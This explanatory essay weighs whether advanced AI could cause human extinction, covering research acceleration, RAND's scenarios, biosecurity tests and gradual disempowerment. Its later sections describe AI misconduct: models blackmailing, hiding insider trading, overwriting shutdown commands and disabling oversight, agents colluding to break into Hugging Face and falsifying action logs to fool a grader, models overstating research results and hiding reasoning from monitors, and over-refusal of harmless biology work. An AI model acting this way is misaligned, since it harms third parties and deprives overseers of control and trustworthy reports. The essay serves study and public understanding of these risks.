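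METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That finding bears directly on the dispute about computing power. Outsiders can't check it, however, because Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

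Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from better software and more computing power, and computing power kept growing at its old rate. If software had supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress, it would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3. Under her square-root formula, software progress that much faster requires 4 to 9 times as much labour, and she raises the estimate to about 10 because the easier ideas have already been found. Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly 12-fold gain.

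She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is close to the speed claim on a small scale. If she is right, researchers who work ten times faster make AI progress only about twice as fast. But the estimate depends heavily on METR's figure. If overall progress were only 1.3 times faster, the same method would imply a gain in labour of 2 to 2.6 times, before allowing for harder ideas.

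In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. AI agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have got the same one-off benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

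Anthropic's own account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, offers some support for this. In a passage quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, the company attributes the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI. METR likewise thinks other causes probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80 percent figure is for the acceleration since then, so AI might have sustained a change that people started. It is hard to choose between these explanations without the redacted evidence.

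### Which parts of the research can AI do?

Company-wide figures combine the work of people and machines. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models alone on choosing which experiments to run, the skill that matters most when computing power is scarce. On each of eight open-ended AI research problems, a model designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI programmer, the same for every model, carried out the experiments so that differences in programming ability wouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever came first.

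The study compared 20 models with the best attempt that any of 24 recruited experts made on each problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first. It could match the experts' scores with less than half the computing power, an efficiency advantage of 2.3 times (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of its attempts cost about one-thirtieth as much as an expert's. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

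The result weakens the objection about computing power, because a researcher who needs half as many experiments can do twice as much research with the same chips. But when Sherburn measured the final scores that models reached, instead of how efficiently they reached them, progress had not accelerated.

They did much worse when they had to come up with the method themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which the research organisation Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of training language models. For comparison, Epoch AI used a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

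Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, adjusted for the extra time Sol's method needed, and seems to have done so by copying older techniques. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Two newer models, whose training data probably described the human method, scored higher but still did not match it.

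Epoch AI tested only one invention, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Still, the two newer models failed, struggling to make a known idea work, which suggests that having the idea was only part of the difficulty.

Models are also weaker than people at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and measured how often they preferred the same one as experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 77 percent of the time and random guessing would give 50 percent. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), models read research published up to 2025 and proposed what to do next. Their proposals matched the broad directions that human researchers took in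 2026, but were much further from the specific approaches those researchers chose. A better researcher might also make different choices, but the Epoch AI test gives little sign that these models were better.

### Would the acceleration feed on itself?

These results suggest that AI is speeding up the people who do AI research more than it is replacing them. METR reached a similar view at Anthropic, where it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". For now, faster AI still leaves people to do much of the work of finding methods and choosing research directions. That limit would disappear if models became good at both.

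An intelligence explosion would require each improvement in AI to speed up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next one. No study has measured that balance directly. A doubling in the rate of progress could be part of an explosion or a single jump to a new steady pace.

A simple example shows how hard it is to tell a steady pace from an accelerating one. One unit here is the progress that Anthropic used to make in a year. At double that pace, a unit takes six months, so the company will make two units in the next year if the pace holds. If each unit instead makes research 50 percent faster, the first takes six months, the second four, and the third just under twelve weeks, so the company will make about 2.75 units in the same year. Both results fall within the range of 1.1 to 2.9 that METR got by analysing one year's data in different ways.

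The two cases then diverge. At a steady pace, the tenth unit would take six months, like the first, and people would have that long to test each new generation before building the next. At the compounding pace, the tenth unit would take less than five days, and any number of units would take less than 18 months in total. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Shortages of chips or data could prevent that, but even the steady pace would produce ten years' worth of progress in five.

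## Could such a system actually cause human extinction?

A capable system with hostile or indifferent goals could probably cause human extinction if it first took lasting control of the world and could keep its machines running without human help. Without that control, extinction would be much harder to cause, because some people would survive almost any single disaster. So the main dispute is whether extinction would follow if humans lost control.

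### Killing most people and killing everyone

There are a little over eight billion people. A disaster that killed 99 percent of them would leave more than 80 million alive. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, calculates that a disease that killed 99.99 percent would still leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, a disaster would have to kill about 99.99994 percent of humanity.

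The last survivors would also be the hardest to reach. Some people live on remote islands, work at polar research stations or serve on submarines, and many others would hide once they knew what was happening. Whatever killed most people would have missed these survivors for a reason, so repeating it might not work.

On the other hand, our species has not existed long enough to have faced every natural danger. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of possible causes, notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened now. It concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but nobody can rule it out. A hostile AI, unlike an asteroid, could also search for survivors.

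### RAND's three scenarios

In RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician to examine whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tested this against nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate climate change.

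Vermeer and his colleagues found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them, but Vermeer writes that even if an AI fired them all, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

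An AI could still help to start a nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways from the RAND study: a government could involve an AI in launch decisions, the AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain unauthorised control of the weapons. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make the first more likely, because leaders would have less time to decide in a crisis. They cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch.

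RAND could not determine whether engineered disease was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. The team thought that someone could probably design diseases that killed nearly everyone they infected, and that an AI could help spread them worldwide. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves. The AI would have to find and kill those people some other way, after the workers who ran its power stations had died.

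Climate change was the clearest threat. People could survive ordinary global warming by moving towards the poles, but there are far more powerful greenhouse gases, and enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of the team's hypothesis, though it says an AI's role is unclear. Somebody would have to produce the gases on an enormous scale and hide the production from international monitoring.

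An attacker might also combine methods. A small population that survived one disaster would be much more vulnerable to the next, even a natural one.

According to the team, an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep running with no humans to maintain it

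They concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all four, but they thought it plausible that someone could build such an AI, perhaps unintentionally. This conclusion is less reassuring than the claim in the article's subtitle that "it wouldn't be that easy".

### Evidence from the laboratory

An AI without robots would need people to do its physical work, and there is some direct evidence of how well people can do such work in biology with AI help. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used a virus that does not cause disease. All the participants could use the internet, and about half could also use the best models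 then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

AI made no significant difference to the main result, the share of people who completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The models often gave people the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

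People with AI did tend to get further. More of them reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Combining data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced people's chances or more than doubled them.

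So few people finished the core tasks that, if AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. The models tested are also more than a year old, and a hostile AI could hire trained biologists, who would be better than novices at spotting its mistakes.

Anthropic's test results for its newer models are more worrying. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for weapons that already exist and a higher one for novel weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5 at the lower threshold.

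A model reaches the higher threshold if it can replace the very specialised experts a well-funded team would need to design and use a novel weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reports that Anthropic judged that this later model could not replace them, mainly because it fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. Anthropic had reworded the threshold in August to cover only the replacement of scarce experts. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), calls that a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other ways a model could help.

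Safeguards on the public version of a model can make misuse harder. In August, Anthropic cut the number of blocked biology requests to Claude Fable 5 by about 85 percent because the model had been refusing too much harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model still refused work in fields such as virology and toxicology. But filters on what customers can ask would be much less useful against a misaligned system running on computers outside the company's control.

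None of this evidence is about extinction. A model could cross both thresholds and help someone kill millions of people, yet have no way to kill the survivors.

### Taking control first

RAND assumed that an AI would try to kill everyone while people could still resist. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), a reply from the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, argues that this was the wrong scenario to study, because an AI would take control first and could then cause extinction by any means, over any length of time. Taking control might require few deaths. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after a German air raid on Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants.

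The occupation supports the argument only in part. The occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, which would have been far harder had they not already controlled the country. Most other Dutch people survived because the occupiers did not want to kill them. Control makes extermination much easier, but whether it happens depends on what the controller wants.

The reply also criticises RAND for considering only three methods, since a superintelligence might think of others. A reader objected that the Observatory should then have described one. Both objections are reasonable, because people can't list every plan available to a mind much smarter than theirs, but they also can't assume that a workable plan exists just because they can't rule one out.

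Sienicki and Sienicki set out what would have to go wrong for a dangerous system to lead to an outcome from which people could not recover. The system's goals would have to be wrong, its makers would have to miss or ignore the danger, and the limits on its access would have to fail. Governments and companies would have to let it operate, and people would have to fail to stop it in time. Even then, the catastrophe would lead to extinction only if efforts to survive it also failed. If someone deliberately misused an obedient system, its goals would not have to be wrong.

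The same analysis separates the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that people survive one. For extinction, the sum is:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction given catastrophe) + P(extinction without a catastrophe)

If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20 percent and the chance that such a catastrophe would kill everyone is 10 percent, the chance of extinction by this route is 2 percent. RAND's findings support a low estimate of the chance that a catastrophe would kill everyone if people still control most of the world when it begins. The Observatory's argument supports a much higher estimate if people have already lost control.

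Some of the protections could fail together, because people would often need the same communications and institutions to prevent a disaster and to recover from it. An off switch could also fail. Its operators would have to notice the danger, find every computer involved, and be willing to shut down a system that hospitals or electricity grids might depend on.

Today's systems may not be able to take the first step toward extinction, which is causing humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged them incapable of this. They would have to get much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

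### Extinction without an attack

People could also lose control even if no AI plans to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. For more than a century, about 60 percent of American national income has gone to workers, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Companies make food and houses because people can pay for them, and people can pay because companies need their work. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives even dictators a reason to keep most of the population alive.

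If machines did nearly all the work, these reasons would weaken. A company that kept people in charge would lose business to faster and cheaper competitors that did not. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less to fear from unhappy citizens. Each change would make the others harder to resist, because companies could use their new wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Even ideologies might become more dangerous. An ideology that kills its followers tends to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it after they were gone.

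People might not notice the problem in time. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before machines can do everything. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but no longer decide where society is going. In the worse one, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can no longer afford to live.

The step from lost influence to extinction is the weakest part of this argument, and Kulveit and colleagues say only that extinction is a plausible result. People without wages could still live by farming if they kept their land, and the owners of AI companies would be rich unless they too lost control of their machines. Kulveit and colleagues think the owners could lose control, because machine labour might become too fast and complicated for anyone to oversee. *Why do we need social singularity?*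 (2026) points out that gradual scenarios like this one also assume technical progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. A war or an economic collapse could stop people from building data centres and end the process early.

If it did continue, growth alone could eventually make the planet uninhabitable. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. All the energy that machines use ends up as heat. If energy use grew about 60-fold, with the extra coming from nuclear power, the waste heat would warm the planet roughly as much as today's greenhouse gases do. After energy use had doubled about 13 times, the waste heat would equal all the incoming sunlight. Long before then, it would be too hot for anyone to survive outdoors. Thirteen doublings would take more than four centuries at 2 percent growth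 a year, but only 13 years in a machine economy that doubled every year.

These figures are rough, and such growth might be impossible. But RAND found that its three scenarios required someone to intend extinction, and this scenario does not. A system whose only goal was to expand could kill everyone as a side effect if nobody could stop it.

### Would an AI need people?

AI systems depend on people to run power stations, make chips and repair machines. RAND's report says that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that wanted to survive would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive.

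This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could kill everyone and outlast them in the near future. It is a much weaker reason for long-term confidence, since a system could cooperate until robots were able to do the work. It might not have to build the robots secretly, because the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe would push companies to automate their own factories and power stations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models made substantial progress on robotics tests and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. That is still a very long way from running the thousands of factories and mines that supply a chip plant.

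An AI's dependence on people for maintenance would also fail to protect them if its goal did not require it to survive. A system carrying out a murderer's instructions, or one whose goal needed only one final act, would not need anyone to maintain it afterwards. It would still have to reach the isolated communities before it stopped working.

### Would trade be more profitable?

Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 1,000 programs or repair 100 pumps in a day, while a person can write one program or repair one pump. In the time it takes to repair a pump, the machine could write ten programs, but the person could write only one. If the machine gives the person five programs for each repair, both are better off. On this view, an AI that killed people would lose useful trading partners.

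The theory shows that both sides can gain from trade at some price, but not that people could live on what they earn. Horses could still pull ploughs after farmers bought tractors, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed, so farmers kept far fewer of them. The machine might also gain more by taking what people own than by trading with them. Feeding one person takes roughly a fifth of a hectare of cropland. Solar panels on the same land could produce an average of about 20 kilowatts, enough to run more than 25 H100 chips. Erdil estimates that each chip does about as much computing as a human brain.

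Trade is therefore most likely to protect people while they can defend their property and machines need things that only people can provide. Once neither is true, trade might do little to protect them. A system might also see free people as a threat, because they could build a rival AI with different goals. But the system could prevent that by taking away their computers, without killing them.

### Might it spare people at small cost?

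The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation of machines that had spread through the solar system could leave the planet alone and give up almost nothing. Even a very slight preference for keeping people alive would be enough reason to do so, and a system trained on human writing might well acquire one.

The usual reply is that a system that places no value on human life would have no reason to spare people, even if doing so took few resources. People rarely move a building site to save an ants' nest, even if moving it would be cheap. Sparing people would also require giving up much more at first, because a young machine economy would depend on the Earth's mines, factories and electricity. An AI that would leave people alone after it had settled the solar system might kill them by accident during this early period.

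It is very hard to say how likely an AI system is to care slightly about people. The answer affects the risk of extinction more than the risk of losing control, because a system that cared a little might still take over the world but leave people a small reserve. People would lose most of what they valued, but the species would survive.

### What speed adds

Speed would help an AI most with taking control. People have to notice an attack, understand it, agree on a response and carry it out, while a fast system could be preparing its next moves. Automatic cut-offs would reduce this advantage, because they can act before anyone understands the problem.

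Speed would help much less with the killing itself, because building a chemical industry, or enough robots to replace human workers, would still take years. Speed also might not supply the expert ideas and judgement that Anthropic found missing when it tested AI on biological weapons tasks, because good ideas and judgement depend partly on how well a system thinks.

This physical work is slow, which gives people time to discover a plan and stop it, but only while they can still intervene. If they had already lost control, the system could take as long as it needed to build its own power stations and factories, even thirty years.

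## What does the behaviour of today's AI systems show?

Today's AI systems sometimes pursue goals that their makers did not intend, and some have knowingly broken rules to do so. This supports the argument's premises that capable systems will have goals and that those goals may be the wrong ones. Investigators can also test part of a third premise, that people would fail to stop such systems, by measuring how long people take to notice and respond to misbehaviour in present ones. Today's systems provide almost no evidence about whether a machine that defeated humanity would kill everyone.

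### Experiments on deception and shutdown

Researchers usually study deception by putting a model in an invented situation and recording what it does. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critical review from the UK AI Security Institute, describes several of these experiments. In one, a model managed a stock portfolio for a company that badly needed better results, and an employee gave it an insider tip. When a manager later asked the model to explain its trades, it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it could not admit to using the tip, then gave a misleading answer. In another, a model read an email revealing that an employee was having an affair, and blackmailed the employee.

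In another experiment, researchers gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through to shut themselves down. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when the researchers had explicitly told them not to. A model that had learned to finish its work might treat the command as an obstacle, as Omohundro's chess robot would.

In a third experiment, researchers told models to pursue a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and added that nothing else mattered. The models then found evidence that their developers wanted something different, and some disabled an oversight mechanism when given the chance. The researchers reported that all five models they named, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were capable of such "scheming". But a model told that nothing else matters is arguably following its instructions when it disables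 the oversight.

Summerfield and colleagues distinguish what a model can do (capability) from what it tends to do unprompted (propensity). A single blackmail message proves that a model can blackmail, but showing that it tends to do so requires many trials, including some without the pressure or the temptation.

Clear examples may also be hard to produce. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that offered rewards for reproducible cases of agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. It received 295 entries and rewarded nine. The low number partly reflects the judges' standards, so it is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave.

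Two other findings make such tests harder to interpret. Models can often tell a test from a real conversation, so they may behave differently when nobody is testing them. Their written reasoning also doesn't always reveal what influenced them. When researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a question, the models often switched to that answer but mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30 percent of cases.

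### The July 2026 break-in

The best-documented case outside these invented scenarios began as a test of hacking ability. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents problems from ExploitGym, a collection of computer security problems. Each agent had to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Each agent was told that any other method would fail. The task was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs, because the specified flaw could not produce the flag. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet.

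METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task started leaving messages in an internal software store the agents shared. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used the store as a message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private collections of code.

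About 95 percent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, running with reduced safeguards.

The agents did not need to attack Hugging Face to get the flags. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task within four hours. But they believed that an automatic grader would read the records of their work and reject flags obtained by cheating. They hoped that material on Hugging Face would show them how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

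METR used an AI system to label the reasons that 100 agents wrote down as they joined the attack. It found that 97 cited an interest in the grader, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in passwords or computing infrastructure more broadly, which the agents could share. Many gave several reasons. The interest in passwords and infrastructure resembles instrumental convergence, since the agents sought access that might be useful before they had a specific use for it.

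Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the task was impossible and its peers were already attacking, and concluded, "We should continue." A few showed some restraint. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, and a third decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, though it went on using stolen credentials. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

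The agents also worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the records METR examined contained false entries, although all the false entries it found were small tests. The agents' written reasoning shows that they were trying to deceive the automatic grader. METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people, which is somewhat reassuring about their motives. But a successful forgery could have misled people too, because they rely on the same records to find out what agents have done.

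Some of the agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results might help the others. One agent, thinking its own chance of success was already close to zero, wrote "Sacrifice rational." This behaviour fits poorly with the idea that AI systems will always protect themselves, but it is consistent with the instrumental argument, under which an agent will protect itself only while that serves its goal. An agent's willingness to stop is therefore weak evidence that its goals are harmless.

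METR's investigation had serious limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material from their report. They had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to review it. They found that its reviews often adopted the agents' viewpoint, so METR's account may be too charitable to the agents.

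### How long people took to respond

OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face about a week after it happened. The table, based on the OpenAI and METR reports, shows that there had been warnings for two months.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another and got unauthorised internet access | An OpenAI team noticed some of this around 26 May |
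| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the software store | After an alert, on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Used the store so heavily that it stopped working | OpenAI found the intrusion and took the store offline |
| 7–8 July | Started communicating again through a new copy of the store | OpenAI had restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July |
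| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator control of some of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it found the link to Hugging Face |

The agents' speed does not explain most of the delay. They did move fast on 11 July, when the share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent within hours. But the staff who responded in June had time to stop the test and decided not to. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test.

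Even after OpenAI understood what had happened, shutting down the models took time. The company blocked the test on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work using that family of research models. On 29 July it shut down another version that it had missed. Finding every copy would have been much harder if some had been running on computers that OpenAI did not control.

The incident also gives mixed evidence about Bostrom's suggestion that copies with the same goals would waste less effort on rivalry. METR saw no sign of agents leaving the useful work to others. They divided up jobs, shared discoveries and agreed on rules for stopping one another's plans. But they also overwrote one another's files, accidentally impersonated one another and made confident but wrong predictions. Their numbers and speed helped them break into a well-defended company, yet hundreds of agents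 worked for days to defeat a check that did not exist, without correcting the mistaken belief that had led them to break in.

### Other incidents

Besides attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents misused at least one other outside website. In September 2026, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* reported that outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that people had edited only about 20 times in the previous decade. OpenAI knew about the episode but had not made it public. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said that it had considered the case similar to others it had already described, and that its disclosure practices needed to expand.

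The public therefore depended on outsiders to learn of this incident. Fortune (2026) notes that no American law required OpenAI to disclose it. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies whose models pose what the law calls systemic risk must report serious incidents within 15 days and the most severe within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

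On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary reporting system and gave six examples of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Forlini's (2026) *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* reports that, in one example, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". The significance of this depends on what the agent had been asked to do and whether the change affected its later behaviour.

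Other companies have had similar problems. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's agents have also escaped test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents and leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR believes most of the 24 happened during real use. Anthropic's own reports on three of its models account for 21 of the 24. A company that publishes more appears more often in such a list, so these figures can't show whose models behave worst.

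### Chimpanzees and "scheming"

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. By 1978, many researchers thought they were close to holding conversations with apes. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded all the sessions with his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. One of Nim's longest "sentences" was 16 signs begging for an orange, which suggested that he signed largely at random until he got what he wanted.

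Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the AI research, which they say relies too much on striking anecdotes, uses too few control conditions, and lacks a clear theory of what would count as scheming. They also object to attributing human motives to models without good evidence. A model that misleads a fictional manager might be completing a familiar kind of story, since its training text contains many examples of human scheming. They argue that claims about a risk this serious need stronger evidence, not that the danger should be dismissed.

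Some of these criticisms don't apply to the Hugging Face attack. Nobody wrote a script that tempted the agents to attack the company, and the computers they broke into were real. METR also counted behaviour across a large set of records instead of presenting only a few memorable quotations. But the setting was unusual, because the agents were supposed to be hacking something, had reduced safeguards, and often had impossible tasks. OpenAI had withdrawn the main model, so METR could not rerun it under different conditions to find out which of these factors mattered.

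Forlini reports that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22 percent, which suggests that difficulty mattered a great deal. A task in that group was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as one outside it. This fits OpenAI's explanation that the behaviour came from an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents in. On this reading, the agents were trying too hard to pass a test and were not hostile to Hugging Face or anyone else.

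### Does the motive matter?

Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whether the agents were hostile, over-persistent or playing a part. Over-persistence is also a mild term for the behaviour Omohundro predicted, in which a system treats safeguards as obstacles to its goal. The sceptical explanation of the attack therefore doesn't really remove the worry about misalignment, though it counts against the claim that the agents are enemies of humanity.

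The motive matters more for predicting what such agents would do next. An agent that attacks only to pass a test has no reason to continue once it has passed, while an agent that seeks power for its own sake does. The first kind of agent is also easier to deal with, because developers can remove impossible tasks and reward agents for admitting failure. But companies want agents for long, difficult jobs, and some of those jobs will turn out to be impossible in ways nobody expected.

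Some agents would not email a stranger under false pretences, so they might also have refused to do something that could kill people. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have caused more severe harm in other circumstances. The few refusals it found show that ethical concerns had some influence, but most of the agents that expressed such concerns carried on.

### Evidence that safeguards and training work

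Some evidence about monitoring is encouraging. AINews reports that OpenAI used its GPT-5.4 model to check conversations with its coding agents. About 1,000 conversations produced alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare, high-stakes cases such as coherent scheming. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, and others that employees would probably have missed. The monitoring also showed that models could be too eager to get around restrictions, especially when a user's request unintentionally encouraged this.

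That is evidence against the idea that ordinary AI agents are constantly plotting against their users. It is weaker evidence about plots that the monitor could not recognise, and a monitor only works where someone has installed it. The Hugging Face attack happened in a research environment with less protection than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI says that the safeguards on those products would have detected the attack. METR did not test this, but thought it likely that one of the safeguards, a filter for hacking, would have blocked many of the agents' actions.

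Safeguards of this kind limit what a system can do without necessarily changing its goals. Better training might change those goals. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the cases it has found in which models learned to earn rewards by cheating, but admits that some still get through. These repairs show that developers can correct many specific faults, though the corrected models may still tend to cheat in situations that nobody has tested.

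Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers monitored models' written reasoning to prevent cheating. The models stopped revealing their intentions there, which suggested that they had learned to hide them. A better test score after such a fix could therefore mean that a model behaves better or that it hides bad behaviour better. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning, which may be one reason the agents in July wrote so openly about cheating and why investigators could find out what they were doing. That openness is valuable, but it could disappear if companies change how they train models.

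### From present systems to a superintelligence

None of these systems could have defeated humanity. Hugging Face shut out the attackers by revoking their access, and a large share of the agents had already stopped the day before, for reasons METR could not determine. No agent had to survive a determined effort by governments and companies to find and disable it. The attack shows that agents can get past the defences of two technology companies, but not that they could overcome everyone who might oppose them.

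These agents also had no realistic chance to take control, so their restraint is limited evidence about how a stronger system would behave, as is the early cooperation of Bostrom's pi-calculating machine. Bad behaviour is also hard to extrapolate. An agent that cheats clumsily might get better at cheating, or its developers might use the failure to train out the habit before the next generation.

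One of the investigators wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the July attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last. People discovered it because the agents triggered alarms and left behind more than 70,000 messages and files. More capable agents with the same goals might make fewer such mistakes, so researchers could see fewer incidents even if the danger had grown.

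## Is concern about extinction the wrong way to think about AI?

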